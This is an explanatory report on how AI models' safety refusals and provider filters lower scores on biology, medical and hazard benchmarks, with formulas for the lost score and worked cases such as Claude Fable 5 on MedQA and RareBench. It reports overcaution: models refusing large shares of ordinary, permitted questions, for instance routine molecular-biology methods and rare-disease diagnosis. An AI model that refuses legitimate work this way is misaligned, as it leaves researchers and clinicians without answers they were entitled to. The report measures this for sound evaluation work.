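# Refusal rates on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity benchmarks, and how far they lower scores

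## What happens when a model declines a test question?

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind measure what their models can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a set scoring method. Some benchmarks cover hazardous knowledge, such as how to grow viruses, make toxic chemicals or break into computer systems. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it is useful for both legitimate work and causing harm. The same companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run filters that stop such requests before an answer comes back.

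A refusal occurs when a test question gets no full answer because the model declines on safety grounds or a filter blocks it. The marking program finds no correct answer and usually records a zero, as it does for a wrong answer. A low score on a virology test might therefore mean that the model knows little virology, or that it knows a great deal but would not answer.

### Why companies and institutes test for hazardous knowledge

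Companies use the scores to decide how heavily to guard a model. Anthropic, for instance, sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, is for models that could significantly help people with only basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied it to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 as a precaution, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model could give such help. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examined how eight companies test for biological risk and found that question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

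OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has thresholds named High and Critical. OpenAI reports that GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model with extra training in biology, met the High threshold but not the Critical one in its biology and chemistry evaluations. It treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity as well as in biology and chemistry, and fitted the safeguards to each model's abilities.

Ho and Berg consider a low score on these benchmarks good evidence that a model adds little risk, but they find a high score ambiguous because a written test doesn't measure manual laboratory skill or access to equipment. If they are right, low scores are the more informative results, but a very capable model can also score low because it refuses questions.

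Outside bodies also run such tests, including the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the research organisation RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. SecureBio tests models that are as close as possible to the version customers will get, which shows what a user could get out of the product. It also asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training, which show what the model could do if somebody got round the safeguards.

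### Four kinds of test item

The simplest test item is a multiple-choice question with one right answer. A harmless, invented example is "Which gas makes bread dough rise? (A) oxygen, (B) nitrogen, (C) carbon dioxide, (D) hydrogen." The model answers with one letter, and a program compares it with the answer key. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a common test of hazardous knowledge, works this way. With four options, a model that guesses at random will get about a quarter of the answers right, while one that refuses every question will get none. Refusing can therefore lower a score on this format more than not knowing the answers.

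A multiple-response question lists several statements, and the model must select exactly the true ones. For example, a question might read, "A jar of home-made yoghurt did not set. Which of these could explain it? (a) The milk was still boiling when the culture went in. (b) The jar stood in the refrigerator all night. (c) The culture was long past its date. (d) The cook used whole milk." The answer is a, b and c, and a model that selects only a and b scores nothing. Four statements allow sixteen selections, so guessing rarely works.

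An open-answer question asks for free text, which a grader marks against a list of points. Suppose the question is: "Tomato seedlings on a windowsill grow tall and pale and then fall over. What is wrong, and what should the gardener do?" The list might require the answer to name lack of light, suggest a brighter spot, and not advise adding fertiliser. World Class Bio, a SecureBio test of 96 questions on very rare expert knowledge, has similar lists of points that an answer must or must not include. Marking by human experts is slow and expensive, so Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, turned to automatic grading for written laboratory protocols.

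In an agentic task, the model works through many steps using tools such as a code interpreter or web search. In a harmless example, the model might be told, "This folder holds a month of records from a library's web server. Find the page that fails most often and write its address to a file." The model has to open the records, write a short program, run it, check the result and save the file. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) point out in *BioSecBench-Refusal* that a refusal at any step can make the whole task fail.

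### Where refusals come from

Some refusals come from the model itself, because the developer rewarded it during safety training for declining certain requests. These are called model refusals, and they can occur wherever the model runs, including on a user's own computer if the developer has published the model's parameters (making it an open-weight model).

Others are provider blocks, which come from filters that the company runs around the model. A filter is a separate program that reads the request, the reply or both, and stops whatever looks dangerous. The case for such filters is that a company often doesn't know who is asking. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* therefore proposes default filters on detailed instructions for manipulating listed pathogens, with fuller access for people who have a genuine need.

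If a provider's filter blocks a request before the model reads it, nobody learns whether the model would have refused it too. Provider blocks outnumbered model refusals in most of the set-ups that Wintermute and colleagues tested, so it was often unclear how the model itself would have responded.

A provider can also change its filters without telling anyone. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tested 52 models on 542 biology prompts and repeated the run for four of them weeks later. None of the refusals from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came from the provider's filter in the earlier run, but almost all of them did in the repeat run in July.

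Evaluators with special access can separate the effects of filters and model refusals. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, OpenAI switched off its biological filters, which left only model refusals. SecureBio also received a helpful-only version, without filters or the trained habit of refusing, which SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* calls "railfree".

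### What a refusal looks like in the log

An evaluator rarely watches a test happen. What remains afterwards is a log of requests and replies, and refusals take several shapes in it.

A plain decline is the easiest to spot: a sentence or two in which the model states that it cannot help.

When a provider's filter blocks a question, the reply often contains no text. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, describes such a reply. It has the status of a success rather than an error, one field gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping, and another usually names a policy area such as "bio" or "cyber". The guide warns that beneficial life-science work and benign security work can also trigger these categories. A marking program that looks only for a letter from A to D will find none and record a wrong answer.

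Filters can also cut a reply off partway through. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, this behaviour began with the Claude 4 models. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports both empty and partial replies on a test of specialist medical questions. Of 305 refused replies, 266 were empty and the other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning that the filter had blocked.

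Programmers can set Anthropic's system to pass a declined request to another Claude model, and an evaluator who overlooks this setting would credit one model with another's answer. Okonkwo and colleagues checked the model name on all 1,945 refused items and found Fable 5 every time.

Redirections are harder to classify. In these, the model declines the question and offers something safer, or shifts from practical detail to general principles without declining. In SecureBio's tests, GPT-5.5 often gave replies like "I can't help with that. However…" and then worked on a less sensitive version of the task. Some of these replies still earned marks on the original task.

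Last, a model may give a partial answer: it explains three steps of a procedure and leaves out the fourth on safety grounds.

### How evaluators count refusals

The easiest way to detect declined questions is to search the log for the signals a provider sends when it blocks an answer. This finds blocks reliably but misses every refusal written by the model itself. The signals differ by company, so Wintermute and colleagues looked for a stop code in Anthropic's replies and for fixed phrases in those of OpenAI and xAI.

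Keyword matching seems good enough to detect blunt refusals but weaker on hedged ones. Okonkwo and colleagues flagged a reply if it carried a refusal code or matched a fixed list of refusal phrases, which was the same for every model. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tried a similar method in *RefusalBench*, a set of 141 protein-design prompts, scanning the first 600 characters of each reply. On a sample of 150 replies, this method agreed with the votes of three language models 97.3% of the time, and all four disagreements concerned hedged refusals.

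The third method gives the transcript to a second language model with written instructions for judging it. Marshall and colleagues combine this with the provider's codes. If the provider returned a refusal code, the reply counts as a refusal. If it didn't and the reply contains text, three models vote on whether the text contains the specific substance the user asked for. If there is no text but the model's written reasoning is recoverable, the judges read that instead. If both are missing, the reply counts as a refusal. The three judges agreed on about 96% of the replies they read. They come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all of which had models in the test, and Marshall and colleagues rely on the majority vote to reduce any bias. Weidener and colleagues chose their judges so that none marked a model from its own company.

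The larger differences are in which replies the judges must count as refusals. Weidener and colleagues sort replies into full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and non-response, and include only the last two in their headline figure. In its agentic tests, SecureBio counts a partial answer as a refusal if the model cites safety concerns.

| Reply in the log | Marshall and colleagues | Weidener and colleagues, headline figure | SecureBio, agentic tests |
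|---|---|---|---|
| Plain decline | refusal | refusal | refusal |
| Provider block | refusal | refusal | refusal |
| "I can't help with that", then a safer topic | refusal | usually outside the count | refusal |
| Partial answer that cites safety | not a refusal | outside the count | refusal |

For an invented log with 20 plain declines, 10 redirections and 10 partial answers that cite safety, Marshall and colleagues would count 30 refusals, SecureBio 40, and Weidener and colleagues as few as 20. None of these counts is wrong. Marshall and colleagues measure whether a model gives out hazardous information, and they don't count partial answers as refusals because these can still contain some. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, states that even an incorrect answer counts as a non-refusal. SecureBio's agentic tests measure ability, so it counts partial answers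 as refusals because they hide some of what the model can do.

Judges can disagree even when they apply the same rules. In Weidener and colleagues' study, all three judges chose different labels for 257 of 12,684 replies, mostly because they disagreed about whether a refusal was direct or indirect. Weidener and colleagues conclude that this doesn't affect their headline figure. That seems too generous, since the figure counts direct refusals but not indirect ones, though only 2% of the replies are involved.

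How a study counts unusable replies may matter more. Weidener and colleagues include truncated and off-topic replies in their headline figure, even when the cause had nothing to do with safety. Wintermute and colleagues count a run that left nothing usable as not blocked. Of their 5,136 runs, 4,627 produced a verdict, so this choice determines how the other 509, or about 10%, are counted.

### Two ways to state the score

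After counting refusals, an evaluator can report accuracy in two ways. Raw accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly, with refusals counted as wrong. Refusal-corrected accuracy, which Okonkwo and colleagues call "scored" accuracy, is the share of answered questions that the model got right.

Suppose a test has 100 questions. The model refuses 20 and answers 80, and 60 of its answers are correct. Its raw accuracy is 60 out of 100, or 60%. Its refusal-corrected accuracy is 60 out of 80, or 75%. The refusal rate, the share of all attempts that end in refusal, is 20%. (Evaluators speak of attempts because they often put each question to the model several times. Marshall and colleagues did so ten times.)

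Raw accuracy is a fair description of the product, since a user who meets a refusal gets no answer, but it is a poor measure of what the model knows. Refusal-corrected accuracy comes closer to measuring that but, unlike raw accuracy in this example, it depends on which responses count as refusals. Suppose 10 of the 20 wrong answers were redirections to general advice, and a second evaluator counts redirections as refusals. The same responses now count as 30 refusals and 70 answers. Raw accuracy is still 60%, but refusal-corrected accuracy rises to 60 out of 70, or about 86%.

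The 75% also doesn't measure how the model would have done on the 20 questions it refused, which may have been harder or easier than the rest. If it had answered them all, it could have scored anywhere from 60% to 80%. The score deflation, meaning the gap between raw accuracy and the score the model would have got by answering every question, could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 20 points.

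## How is the lost score calculated?

The range of 0 to 20 points in that example comes from a short formula, which works for any test that gives no marks for refusals. It uses three quantities:

- r, the refusal rate
- a, the model's accuracy on the questions it answered
- q, the accuracy the model would have had on the questions it refused

An evaluator can work out r and a from the log. Nobody can work out q that way, because the answers don't exist.

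The model answers a share 1 − r of the questions and gets a share a of those right, so:

raw accuracy = (1 − r) × a

If it had answered everything, the refused questions would have added r × q:

full score = (1 − r) × a + r × q

Score deflation is the difference between the two:

score deflation = r × q

(Some tests give partial credit to refused attempts. If that credit averages c, the loss is r × (q − c).)

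The value of q ranges from 0, where the model would have got every refused question wrong and refusing didn't lower its score, to 1, where it would have got them all right and the deflation equals r. Refusals therefore can't lower the score by more than the refusal rate. For example, a model that refuses 2% of a test loses at most 2 points.

On a multiple-choice test, random guessing gives a more realistic floor than 0. With four options, q would be about a quarter, so the deflation would be about r/4, or 5 points in the example with 20 refusals out of 100. A model can do worse than chance on questions with tempting wrong options, so this isn't a strict minimum. On open-answer questions, guesses are almost never right, so the floor stays near 0.

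Refusal-corrected accuracy is raw accuracy divided by (1 − r), which equals a. It matches the full score only if q = a, meaning the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others. Otherwise it differs from the full score by r × (a − q). In the example, the corrected figure is 75%. If the model would have got only 8 of the 20 refused questions right, its full score would be 68%, and the corrected figure would be 7 points too high. If it would have got 18 right, the full score would be 78%, and the corrected figure would be 3 points too low.

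Statisticians treat this as a missing-data problem. In *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023) define a "counterfactual score" for programs that may decline to classify an input: the expected score if the program had not been allowed to decline. Accuracy on the answered items represents this score only if the missing items are a purely random subset, which they call unrealistic. These programs usually decline when they are unsure, so q (the accuracy they would have had on the declined items) tends to be lower than a (their accuracy on the answered items). Safety refusals depend on a question's subject, which the model may know well or badly, so q could be higher or lower than a.

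### A worked case: Claude Fable 5 on a medical exam

Okonkwo and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5, two older Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6) and OpenAI's GPT-5 on eight medical benchmarks. One benchmark, MedQA, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It doesn't test hazardous knowledge, but the published counts are detailed enough to calculate the lost score.

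Fable 5 refused 222 of the 1,273 questions, so r is 17.4%. It answered the other 1,051 and got 1,015 right, so a is 96.6%. Its raw accuracy is 1,015 out of 1,273, or 79.7%. The other three models refused at most 0.4% of the questions and scored between 94.3% and 96.0%.

The table gives Fable 5's full score under five assumptions about the 222 refused questions, calculated from those counts.

| If Fable 5 had answered the 222 refused questions and got... | Full score | Score deflation |
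|---|---|---|
| none right (q = 0) | 79.7% | 0 points |
| a quarter right, by guessing among four options | 84.1% | 4.4 points |
| 179 right | 93.8% | 14.1 points |
| 96.6% right, as on the answered questions (q = a) | 96.6% | 16.8 points |
| all right (q = 1) | 97.2% | 17.4 points |

The figure of 179 comes from another count in the study. Fable 5 missed 258 questions, of which it refused 222 and answered 36 incorrectly. All three other models answered 215 of the 258 correctly. At most 36 of those 215 were questions Fable 5 answered incorrectly, so it must have refused at least 179 of them. If it had answered those 179 correctly, its score would have been between 93.8% and 97.2%, depending on how many of the other 43 refused questions it got right.

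Fable 5's record on similar questions suggests that it would have got nearly all of the 179 refused questions right. The published scores imply that the other three models missed 51, 64 and 73 questions, which leaves at least 1,085 that all three got right, even if no two missed the same question. Fable 5 refused at most 215 of those, so it answered at least 870, and it got at most 36 wrong, or about 4%. An error rate of 4% on the 179 refused questions would lower the bottom of the range by only about half a point. This estimate assumes that the refused questions were no harder for Fable 5 than the others that all three rivals got right.

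### Does Fable 5 lead once refusals are left out?

Okonkwo and colleagues find that, with refusals excluded, Fable 5 matches or beats the other models on every benchmark in the study. For MedQA, they compare its 96.6% with GPT-5's 96.0%. But Fable 5's score covers only the 1,051 questions it answered, while GPT-5's covers all 1,273.

A fair comparison would score both models on the same 1,051 questions. Okonkwo and colleagues must have had the data for this, since they compared the models question by question to find the 215, but they don't report it. The published counts give only a range. GPT-5 made 51 errors on the whole test. On the 222 questions that Fable 5 refused, GPT-5 got at least 179 right, so it made at most 43 errors. That leaves between 8 and 51 errors on the shared 1,051 questions, where Fable 5 made 36, so either model could be ahead.

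Fable 5 could still rank anywhere from first to last on the full scores, because the range of 93.8% to 97.2% includes the scores of all three other models. To match GPT-5's 1,222 correct answers, it would have needed to answer 207 of the 222 refused questions correctly.

The same check gives different results on the study's other text tests with fixed answers. PubMedQA asks yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts, and MedXpertQA Text has questions from specialist board exams.

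| Test | Refused by Fable 5 | Raw accuracy | Refusal-corrected accuracy | Possible full score | Best raw score among the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 222 of 1,273 | 79.7% | 96.6% | 79.7% to 97.2% | 96.0% |
| PubMedQA | 200 of 1,000 | 65.0% | 81.3% | 65.0% to 85.0% | 76.6% |
| MedXpertQA Text | 305 of 2,450 | 57.7% | 66.1% | 57.7% to about 70% | 54.6% |

Fable 5 leads on MedXpertQA Text even if we assume it would have got every refused question wrong. On PubMedQA, it would have needed to get 116 of the 200 refused questions (58%) right to tie with Opus 4.6. It got 81% of the answered questions right, so a lead seems likely but isn't proven. We can't tell whether it leads on MedQA.

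Okonkwo and colleagues have better support for a more modest conclusion, that Fable 5's raw scores on MedQA and PubMedQA are no evidence that it knows less about medicine than the older Claude models. Its raw scores are well below theirs, but there are enough refusals to account for the whole drop on both tests.

### Refused questions are not a random sample

Most of the MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused came from Step 1, the first stage of the US medical licensing exam, which covers basic science such as physiology and pharmacology. Step 1 questions made up 92.3% of the refused items but only 45.1% of the answered ones. Fable 5 therefore refused about 205 of the 679 Step 1 questions (30%) and about 17 of the other 594 (3%). As a result, the 96.6% score comes from a set of questions with less basic science than the full test.

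RareBench, a more extreme case, lists a patient's symptoms and asks for ten possible rare diseases, ranked by likelihood. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases, while the other three models refused none. The original prompt told the model it was a decision support system assisting a specialist physician, so Okonkwo and colleagues reran the 1,115 refused cases with a neutral prompt that gave it no such role. Fable 5 again refused 1,011 of them and answered 104.

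It ranked the correct disease first in 41 of those 104 cases, or 39.4%. The other models scored between 20.9% and 27.7%, but on the whole benchmark and with the original prompt. Okonkwo and colleagues warn that the 104 cases are a self-selected group.

The breakdown by source shows how unusual the answered cases are. The paper presents the refusal rates for RareBench's four source collections as results of the original prompt. However, they correspond to 1,011 refusals out of 1,115 cases, which is the rerun's result, so they almost certainly describe the rerun. If so, Fable 5 answered 42 of the 82 cases from the HMS collection but only 2 of the 624 from RAMEDIS, where the refused cases were mostly severe inherited metabolic disorders in children. RAMEDIS supplied more than half of the rerun's cases and about 2% of its answers. The 39.4% figure is therefore almost no evidence of how well Fable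 5 diagnoses metabolic disease.

A test closer to hazardous biology has the same problem. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) asked five language models to screen 200 protein sequences. Half were harmless, and half were "toxin proxies", which stood in for more dangerous agents. The models had to reply "allow", "flag" or "refuse". The verdict "refuse" is a valid answer meaning that the sequence looks hazardous, while a refusal means that the model declined to give any verdict. Three models never declined, but the other two, both Claude models, often did. The accuracy figures below are calculated from the published counts.

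| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxin proxies refused | 57 of 100 | 71 of 100 |
| Harmless sequences refused | 37 of 100 | 18 of 100 |
| Toxin proxies recognised, among those answered | 2 of 43 | 11 of 29 |
| Harmless sequences allowed, among those answered | 63 of 63 | 82 of 82 |
| Raw accuracy | 32.5% | 46.5% |
| Refusal-corrected accuracy | 61.3% | 83.8% |
| Accuracy on answered items, with both groups weighted equally | 52.3% | 69.0% |

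Opus 4.8's corrected accuracy of 83.8% is high mainly because 82 of the 111 sequences it answered were harmless, and it allowed all of them. Giving toxins and harmless sequences equal weight, as in the full set, lowers its accuracy by about 15 points. The same weighting lowers Sonnet 5's accuracy to 52.3%, barely above the 50% that a program would score by allowing every sequence.

Equal weighting corrects for the mix of toxins and harmless sequences but not for differences within each group. For example, Opus 4.8 may have declined exactly the toxins it had recognised. Ali and colleagues therefore also tried counting every refusal as a hazard warning. Opus 4.8 would then have caught 82 of the 100 toxin proxies and raised 18 false alarms, and Sonnet 5 would have caught 59 and raised 37. In a larger run with 844 sequences, Opus 4.8 recognised 28% of the toxin proxies it answered, but caught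 83% of all toxin proxies if refusals counted as warnings. Ali and colleagues caution that a refusal is a policy response that correlates with hazard and doesn't prove that the model identified the toxin.

On its biology benchmarks, LatchBio also found that Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, systematically refused some categories of task more than others. This matters most on tests of hazardous knowledge, because the questions a model refuses are likely to be the ones the evaluator most wants answered.

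### Why small answered sets give wide error margins

Refusals also make a, the accuracy on answered questions, less certain because there are fewer answers to average. For n answered questions, the usual 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n). If a is 75%, the margin is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 answers, 8 for 100 and 12 for 48. A model that refused half of World Class Bio, SecureBio's 96-question test, would leave 48 answers.

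Fable 5's original run on RareBench produced only six usable answers. Okonkwo and colleagues report that 0.36% of its first diagnoses were correct and say they calculated this from the six responses. No count out of six gives 0.36%, but four out of 1,122 does, so their figure still includes the refusals. Four correct out of six is 67%, with a 95% interval of 30% to 90% by the study's method.

On PathVQA, a test about images of diseased tissue, Fable 5 refused 71 of 171 questions and scored 29.3% on the rest (interval 21.2% to 38.9%). Opus 4.8 scored 21.6% on the whole set (interval 16.1% to 28.4%). The intervals overlap, so Fable 5's lead is uncertain even before allowing for the different sets of questions. Such intervals cover only chance variation, not the bias that arises when the refused questions differ from the others. That bias can be much larger, and it doesn't shrink as the test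 grows.

The refusal rate can be wrong too. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study of how safety training affects what models reveal about different cultures, used a language model to label refusals and then had people check 500 of them. They judged that 136 (27%) contained a substantive answer. Correcting for such mistakes lowered the study's estimate of the points lost to safety training from 7.3 to 6.2 on average across 26 models, and from 20.5 to 1.9 for one small model. That labelling method would be risky on a hazard test, where the refusal rate sets the upper limit on how far refusals can lower the score.

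### What evaluators can do about the missing answers

The safest remedy is to report the range of scores from q = 0 to q = 1 alongside the raw score, which requires no assumption about the missing answers. The range is informative when the refusal rate is low or the gap between models is large, as on MedXpertQA Text, but it provides very little information at high refusal rates. Across both RareBench prompts, Fable 5 ranked the correct disease first in 45 of 1,122 cases and left 1,011 unanswered, so its full score could be anywhere from 4% to 94%.

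An evaluator can also estimate the full score statistically. Choe and colleagues use the answered questions to learn how accuracy varies with the kind of question, then estimate the score on the whole test. Their method needs only one attempt at each question, but the test questions must be independent of the training data, which is hard to guarantee for a public benchmark, and every question must have some chance of getting an answer. Asking each question several times helps to check the second condition, since a model that refuses a question in eight attempts out of ten still answers it twice. If a filter blocks a question every time, neither the statistics nor the repetition can show how well the model would have done on it. The estimate may also be too low for reasoning models. If a model declines because the answer it has worked out is dangerous, the refused attempts are the ones that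 would have been right.

Evaluators can also replace refusals with another model's answers. The MedQA figure of 179 is a cautious version of this, since it counts only questions that three other models all got right. Anthropic's fallback setting automates the replacement by passing declined requests to another Claude model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports results from Vals AI, a company that tests models, on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

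The gap of 37.6 points is the share of the test that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the questions. It can't have refused more than 44.4%, because it answered 55.56% correctly itself. Opus 4.8 therefore got at least 85% of the refused questions right, so they can't have been especially hard. A very large loss in one subject can barely change an overall average. Across all of Vals AI's tests, the choice between the two scoring methods moved the overall score by only 0.22 points, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

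A score filled in by a fallback model reflects the work of two models. Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing company, placed Fable 5 first on its index with fallback switched on, and Opus 4.8 handled about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions, The Decoder reports a score of 53.3% with fallback and a fallback rate of 9%, so Opus 4.8 could have earned as many as 9 of those points. Such a score fairly describes what a customer with fallback gets, but it probably underestimates Fable 5's own ability somewhat wherever Opus 4.8 is the weaker model.

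To rank models, it is usually best to compare them only on questions they all answered. This removes the mismatch in the MedQA comparison and doesn't require guessing q, but it changes what the test measures. On RareBench, the shared set would have at most six cases. On a test of hazardous biology, the shared set would exclude every question the most cautious model refused, so the ranking might be a poor measure of dangerous knowledge.

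None of these methods measures q itself, because that requires a version of the model that doesn't refuse, which outside evaluators rarely have. For Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 might serve as that version. Anthropic (2026) describes the two as configurations of one model and says Fable 5 has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

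## How often do models refuse biology and chemistry questions, and what does it cost them?

Refusal rates on written biology tests range from zero to over 90%, depending on the model and the test. The most detailed counts come from SecureBio, which tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026 and compared them with older models. OpenAI had switched off its biological filters, as it had for GPT-5.6 Sol, so all of GPT-5.5's refusals came from the model itself. SecureBio ran its question-and-answer tests on the newer version, at a very high reasoning setting.

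### SecureBio's four biology tests

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, many with images, about practical laboratory work with viruses, such as finding out why an experiment failed. SecureBio excluded overtly hazardous material from it. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs, such as putting DNA into bacteria or detecting a protein in a sample. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has similar practical questions about the influenza viruses, coronaviruses and poxviruses that a panel of experts considered especially worrying for misuse. All three tests use multiple-response questions, while World Class Bio uses open-answer questions.

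| Test | Questions | Typical expert score | GPT-5.5 score | Refused by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 322 | 22.1% | 52.0% | none |
| Molecular Biology | 200 | below 33% | 56.2% | none |
| Human Pathogen | 100 | below 31% | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| World Class Biology | 96 | below 14% | 53.2% | 4.9% |

The expert figure for virology is the average for 36 specialists, as quoted by OpenAI. The other three expert figures and the sizes of the Molecular Biology and Human Pathogen tests come from *Beam Model Technical Report*. The Human Pathogen test's size is from its July 2026 release, so SecureBio may have used a slightly different set in April.

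Refusals lowered GPT-5.5's scores only slightly, by at most 0.1 points on the Human Pathogen test and 4.9 points on World Class Biology. However the refusals are scored, GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on the first three tests and all but one on World Class Biology, and that expert had answered only two questions.

SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with the filters off, so a customer might have seen more refusals. The model also refused far more often on SecureBio's agentic tasks, so its near-zero refusal rates apply only to written questions.

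### Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over half of the questions on the Molecular Biology test, even though the test covers routine methods. Raw accuracy counts refusals as wrong, so its score must have been below 50%, compared with 56.2% for GPT-5.5. On the questions it answered, however, it scored higher than GPT-5.5.

How refusals are scored may also change how Opus 4 compares with human experts. If Opus 4 answered half the questions and got 57% of those right, its raw accuracy would be about 28%, below the 33% expert reference. If it got 70% of those right, it would be 35%, just above the reference. Its corrected score is well above 33% in both cases.

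The effect is much larger on the Human Pathogen test, where Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions. Its raw accuracy is below 10%, far short of the 31% expert reference. But SecureBio lists it as one of only two models with a higher refusal-corrected accuracy than GPT-5.5, which scored 64.7% and beat every expert.

Neither placing is very reliable. Suppose Opus 4 answered a full 10% of the questions and got 65% of those right. Its raw accuracy would be 6.5%, but if it had answered every question, its score could have been anywhere from 6.5% to 96.5%. On a 100-question test, 10% is ten questions, so the usual formula gives the 65% a margin of error of about 30 points. SecureBio's repeated runs don't reduce that error much if Opus 4 answers the same ten questions every time.

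To account for refusals, SecureBio's charts fade the data points of models that refused more than 25% of a test and add a warning sign above 90%. For the Molecular Biology test, SecureBio claims only that GPT-5.5 scored higher than any leading model that answered more than half the questions.

The other model that beat GPT-5.5 on corrected Human Pathogen scores was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which refused 35% of the questions. It answered the other 65%, which is a much better basis for an estimate. If its corrected accuracy was only just above 64.7%, its raw accuracy was about 42%. Refusals then lowered its score by up to 35 points, or by about 23 if it would have done equally well on the questions it refused. Even 42% is comfortably above the expert reference, so GPT-5.4 outscores the experts with or without the correction, though the correction does change how it compares with GPT-5.5.

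It's hard to tell which of the two OpenAI models is more knowledgeable. GPT-5.4's corrected score is only just above GPT-5.5's, and GPT-5.4 would have needed to get nearly 65% of the refused questions right to match GPT-5.5 on the full test. That is plausible if the refused questions were about as hard as the rest, but unlikely if they were harder.

The fall in refusals from 35% to 0.1% may also overstate how much OpenAI changed the model. On the BioTIER prompts, GPT-5.4's figures included refusals by OpenAI's filters, which were off for GPT-5.5. If SecureBio also had the filters on when it ran GPT-5.4 on the Human Pathogen test, some of the refusals there came from the filters, not the model. The test date also matters, because SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that BioTIER scores change from one day to the next.

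### World Class Biology: nearly equal raw scores, different corrected ones

Three older OpenAI models each refused about 16% of the questions in World Class Biology. SecureBio gives their corrected scores, and multiplying each by 0.84, the share of questions answered, gives the raw score. GPT-5.2 Pro's corrected score of 63.2% therefore corresponds to a raw score of about 53.1%.

GPT-5.5's published 53.2% is most likely a raw score, because SecureBio ranks the model second among the leading models it tested, but three models score higher after correction. If so, GPT-5.5's corrected score is 53.2% divided by 0.951, or 55.9%.

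| Model | Refused | Raw accuracy | Refusal-corrected accuracy | Possible full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | about 16% | 53.1% | 63.2% | 53.1% to 69.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 16% | 48.0% | 57.2% | 48.0% to 64.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | about 16% | 47.2% | 56.2% | 47.2% to 63.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.9% | 53.2% | 55.9% | 53.2% to 58.1% |

GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.5 have the same raw accuracy, but GPT-5.2 Pro is about 7 points ahead after correction for refusals. It probably would have scored higher than GPT-5.5 if neither model had refused any questions. Even if its accuracy on the refused questions had been only half its accuracy on the others, its full score would be 58.2%, slightly above the highest score GPT-5.5 could have got. This conclusion is somewhat uncertain because SecureBio gives GPT-5.2 Pro's score an error margin of 3.8 points, several times wider than those of the other models.

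The correction also changes the order of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2, but this change isn't convincing because the two corrected scores differ by 0.3 points, less than GPT-5.2's own margin of 0.8. GPT-5.2 would have matched GPT-5.5's corrected score if it had answered about 54% of its refused questions correctly, and nobody knows whether it would have.

All four models score far above the 14% expert reference on either measure, so refusals don't change the comparison with experts on this test.

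The formula can also rule out refusals as the full explanation for a change in score. OpenAI's July 2026 report on GPT-5.6 gives GPT-5.5 a World Class Biology score of 59.7%, 6.5 points above the April figure. Answering every refused question correctly would have raised the April score only to 58.1%, so something else must have changed, perhaps the model version, the settings or the marking.

SecureBio also tested the newer GPT-5.6 Sol with filters off. It scored about 68% on World Class Biology, 60% on Molecular Biology and 54% on Virology, all higher than GPT-5.5. SecureBio's published summary doesn't include refusal counts for these scores, so it is unclear how much, if any, of the gain on World Class Biology came from fewer refusals.

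### When refusals count as correct answers

OpenAI built a test with the company Gryphon Scientific that has 60 four-option multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge that people rarely write down and on fixing failed experiments. Models sometimes refuse these questions or give a "safe completion", a reply that stays on the subject but doesn't fully answer. OpenAI therefore reports two scores, one that counts all refusals and safe completions as wrong and one that counts them all as right.

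GPT-5.4 scored 65% by the first method and 83.8% by the second. If no refusal or safe completion had already earned credit under the first method, the 18.8-point difference is the share of replies that were refusals or safe completions, or about 11 of the 60 questions. Dividing 65% by the remaining 81.2% gives a refusal-corrected accuracy of 80.0%.

OpenAI's expert baseline for this test is also 80%, based on the most common expert answer to each question. Whether GPT-5.4 matches the experts depends on how the 11 questions it refused are treated. It is 15 points below them on raw accuracy, level with them after correction, and 3.8 points above them if every refusal counts as a success. With random guesses on the refused questions, it would have scored about 70%.

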